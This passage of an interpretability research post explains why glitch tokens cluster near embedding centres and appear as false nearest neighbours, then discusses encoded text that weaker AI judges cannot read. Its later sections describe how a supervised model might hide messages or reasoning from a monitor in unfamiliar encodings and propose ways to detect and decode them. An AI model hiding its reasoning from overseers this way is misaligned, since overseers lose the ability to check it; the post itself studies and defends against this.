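where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $f$ the list of frequencies. The match was close for most of the vocabulary. For the rarest tokens, the predicted frequencies were consistently too high, and a plot of the vectors showed those tokens clumped together. Two rare tokens can therefore be near neighbours just because both are rare.

The same effect led to the discovery of the first glitch tokens. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins list tokens' distances from the centre of the cloud, which is the average of all vectors. In GPT-J the mean distance is 1.00, but `_SolidGoldMagikarp` is only 0.063 from the centre. Judging by their positions in the vocabulary, 10 of the 19 tokens listed as closest to GPT-J's centre are single bytes that can't occur in valid UTF-8. This is strong evidence that GPT-J's untrained tokens are at the centre.

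A token at the centre appears close to everything. If $a$ and $b$ are two vectors measured from the centre, then

$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b.$$

For two unrelated tokens, $a \cdot b$ is roughly zero, so two ordinary GPT-J tokens are about $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$ apart. An ordinary token and a glitch token are only about 1.00 apart. Another ordinary token is closer than the glitch token only if its cosine similarity is above 0.5. Many words have few neighbours that similar, so glitch tokens appear in their lists of nearest neighbours. A reader told Rumbelow and Watkins that statisticians call this hubness.

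Cosine similarity doesn't solve the problem, because it is usually measured from zero rather than from the average vector. Suppose every vector is the average vector plus an unrelated part of its own. If two ordinary tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.09, each has a similarity of $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$ to the average. Because 0.3 is higher than 0.09, a token near the average will again appear in almost every list.

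### Why tied and untied models differ

GPT-J has separate input and output embedding matrices, so the input embeddings of tokens it never saw in training received no updates apart from any weight decay. These vectors stayed short, which put them near the centre of the embedding space.

In a tied model, the output side pushes all unseen tokens in a shared direction, and where they end up depends on how far the other tokens have spread. Both GPT-2 models that Rumbelow and Watkins measured have tied embeddings, but they gave opposite results. In the smallest GPT-2, the 21 tokens listed as closest to the centre, many of them glitch tokens, were 1.53 to 1.54 away, compared with an average of 3.39. In GPT-2 XL, the tokens listed as farthest were 3.32 to 3.34 away, compared with an average of 1.84, and the closest were very common words such as `_It` and `_That`. Within each model, the glitch tokens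 are at nearly the same distance from the centre, as one would expect if they form a clump. Why the clump is closer to the centre than average in one model and farther in the other remains unexplained.

A vector's length is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the model ties its embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B after 20 billion tokens of training. In the untied embedding matrix, nearly all rows still had lengths of 0.8 to 1.0, whatever the token's frequency. In the tied matrix and the untied unembedding matrix, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased, so a rare token and a very common one can have vectors of the same length. During the first 1,000 steps of training the tied model, about 70 percent of the gradient came from the output side, which explains why the tied matrix resembles an unembedding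 matrix.

These lengths come from an early stage of training. In the later OLMo model that Land and Bartolo studied, embedding row length did track frequency closely, so the stage of training also matters.

### Precautions for tools that look up nearby tokens

Anyone listing a vector's nearest tokens should first exclude those that look under-trained, using a measure suited to the model's design. Subtracting the average vector removes some of the general bias, but not a cluster of tokens that lies away from that average. Repeating the search with random vectors of the same length is a useful control, because tokens that appear just as often in those lists provide no information about the original vector.

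The logit lens, which scores internal vectors against the unembedding matrix, should be less vulnerable to unseen tokens at the last layer, where they get very low scores, but this may not hold in earlier layers. Land and Bartolo's explanation implies that the low scores depend on a component that only the final vectors contain. If so, unseen tokens could score well on earlier vectors.

Prompt-search methods look for an input that produces a chosen output. Rumbelow and Watkins were working on such a method when they found the glitch tokens. Some of these methods search among all possible vectors and then replace each result with the nearest real token. A glitch token near the centre of the embedding space may be chosen just because it is close to everything. Even if the resulting prompt works, the token may be disrupting the model rather than conveying a meaning. One check is to replace it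 with another under-trained token. If the effect remains, it doesn't depend on that particular token. Another check is to convert the prompt to text and tokenize it again, because the tokenizer may not produce the same tokens the search found.

### Text that people can't read

Whether a text makes sense to people is a poor guide to whether it makes sense to a model. Text that looks meaningless to people isn't necessarily noise, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when asked, deciphered English written in more than a thousand unfamiliar encodings. And a string that looks readable to people, such as `_SolidGoldMagikarp`, may mean nothing to a model.

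Rare tokens and encodings affect any interpretability method that relies on a reader to interpret examples. Researchers often have one language model describe the texts that activate part of another. If the describing model can't decode those texts, it may describe the part as responding to random symbols when it responds to a word encoded in them.

Erziev raises a similar concern about language models that judge whether another model's output is safe. His results give a rough estimate of how much such a judge could miss. Without any hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood 301 encodings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to understand 236 of them, or 78 percent. A judge that expects encoded text would do better, and some of Haiku's failures may be due to chance.

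One solution would be to have a model judge its own output, but Erziev notes that models tend to favour their own answers. He also warns that a stronger model supervised by a weaker one might learn to switch to a language the weaker one can't read. This risk would shrink if models came to understand the same encodings.

None of this shows that models write in such encodings unprompted. Erziev measured how well they read messages he had encoded, and he explicitly asked for encoded answers when he wanted them. Fang and Marks's model reasoned in ROT13 because they had trained it to. To hide something from a judge, a model would also have to write the encoding accurately and have some reason to use it.

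Researchers could search records of models' written reasoning for encodings that the models used unprompted. They would find passages that people can't read, replace each with random characters of the same kind, and let the model continue. If its answer stays the same, the passage probably didn't affect it. If the answer changes, the researchers would decode the passage and replace it with its plain meaning. A model that relied on that meaning should then return to its original answer.

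### A circuit study of offset decoding

Erziev calls for interpretability research on how models read these encodings. Earlier work suggests models could treat the last byte of each character as a letter and ignore the repeated bytes before it. A circuit study would identify the parts of the network that do this and test whether those parts are necessary and sufficient.

With an open model such as Qwen2.5 32B, the study could proceed as follows:

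1. Encode random letters in one Unicode block and train a simple classifier at each layer to identify the plain letter from the vector at its last byte. Then test it on a different block. If it still works, the model represents letters from both blocks in a similar way.
2. Find the attention heads that read the earlier bytes of each character, and switch them off one at a time. If decoding fails but the classifier still finds the letters, the heads probably help the model combine letters, not recognize them.
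3. Between messages that differ by one letter, copy the outputs of individual heads and feed-forward blocks instead of whole vectors. The parts that change the decoded letter are candidates for the circuit.
4. Replace the output of every other part with its average over many messages. If the model still decodes the text, the candidates are sufficient. Switching off only the candidates tests whether they are necessary.

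Running the same interventions on ordinary English, Chinese, base64 and ROT13 would show whether the circuit is specific to offsets. Erziev guesses that models read text with fillers, such as "a!b!r!a!", in the same way as shifted characters. If he is right, switching off the heads that skip the exclamation marks should also impair offset decoding.

The circuit should also predict the model's errors at slightly larger offsets. If a classifier works across many blocks, a monitor could also apply it to the model's internal vectors to read an encoded message without knowing the encoding in advance.
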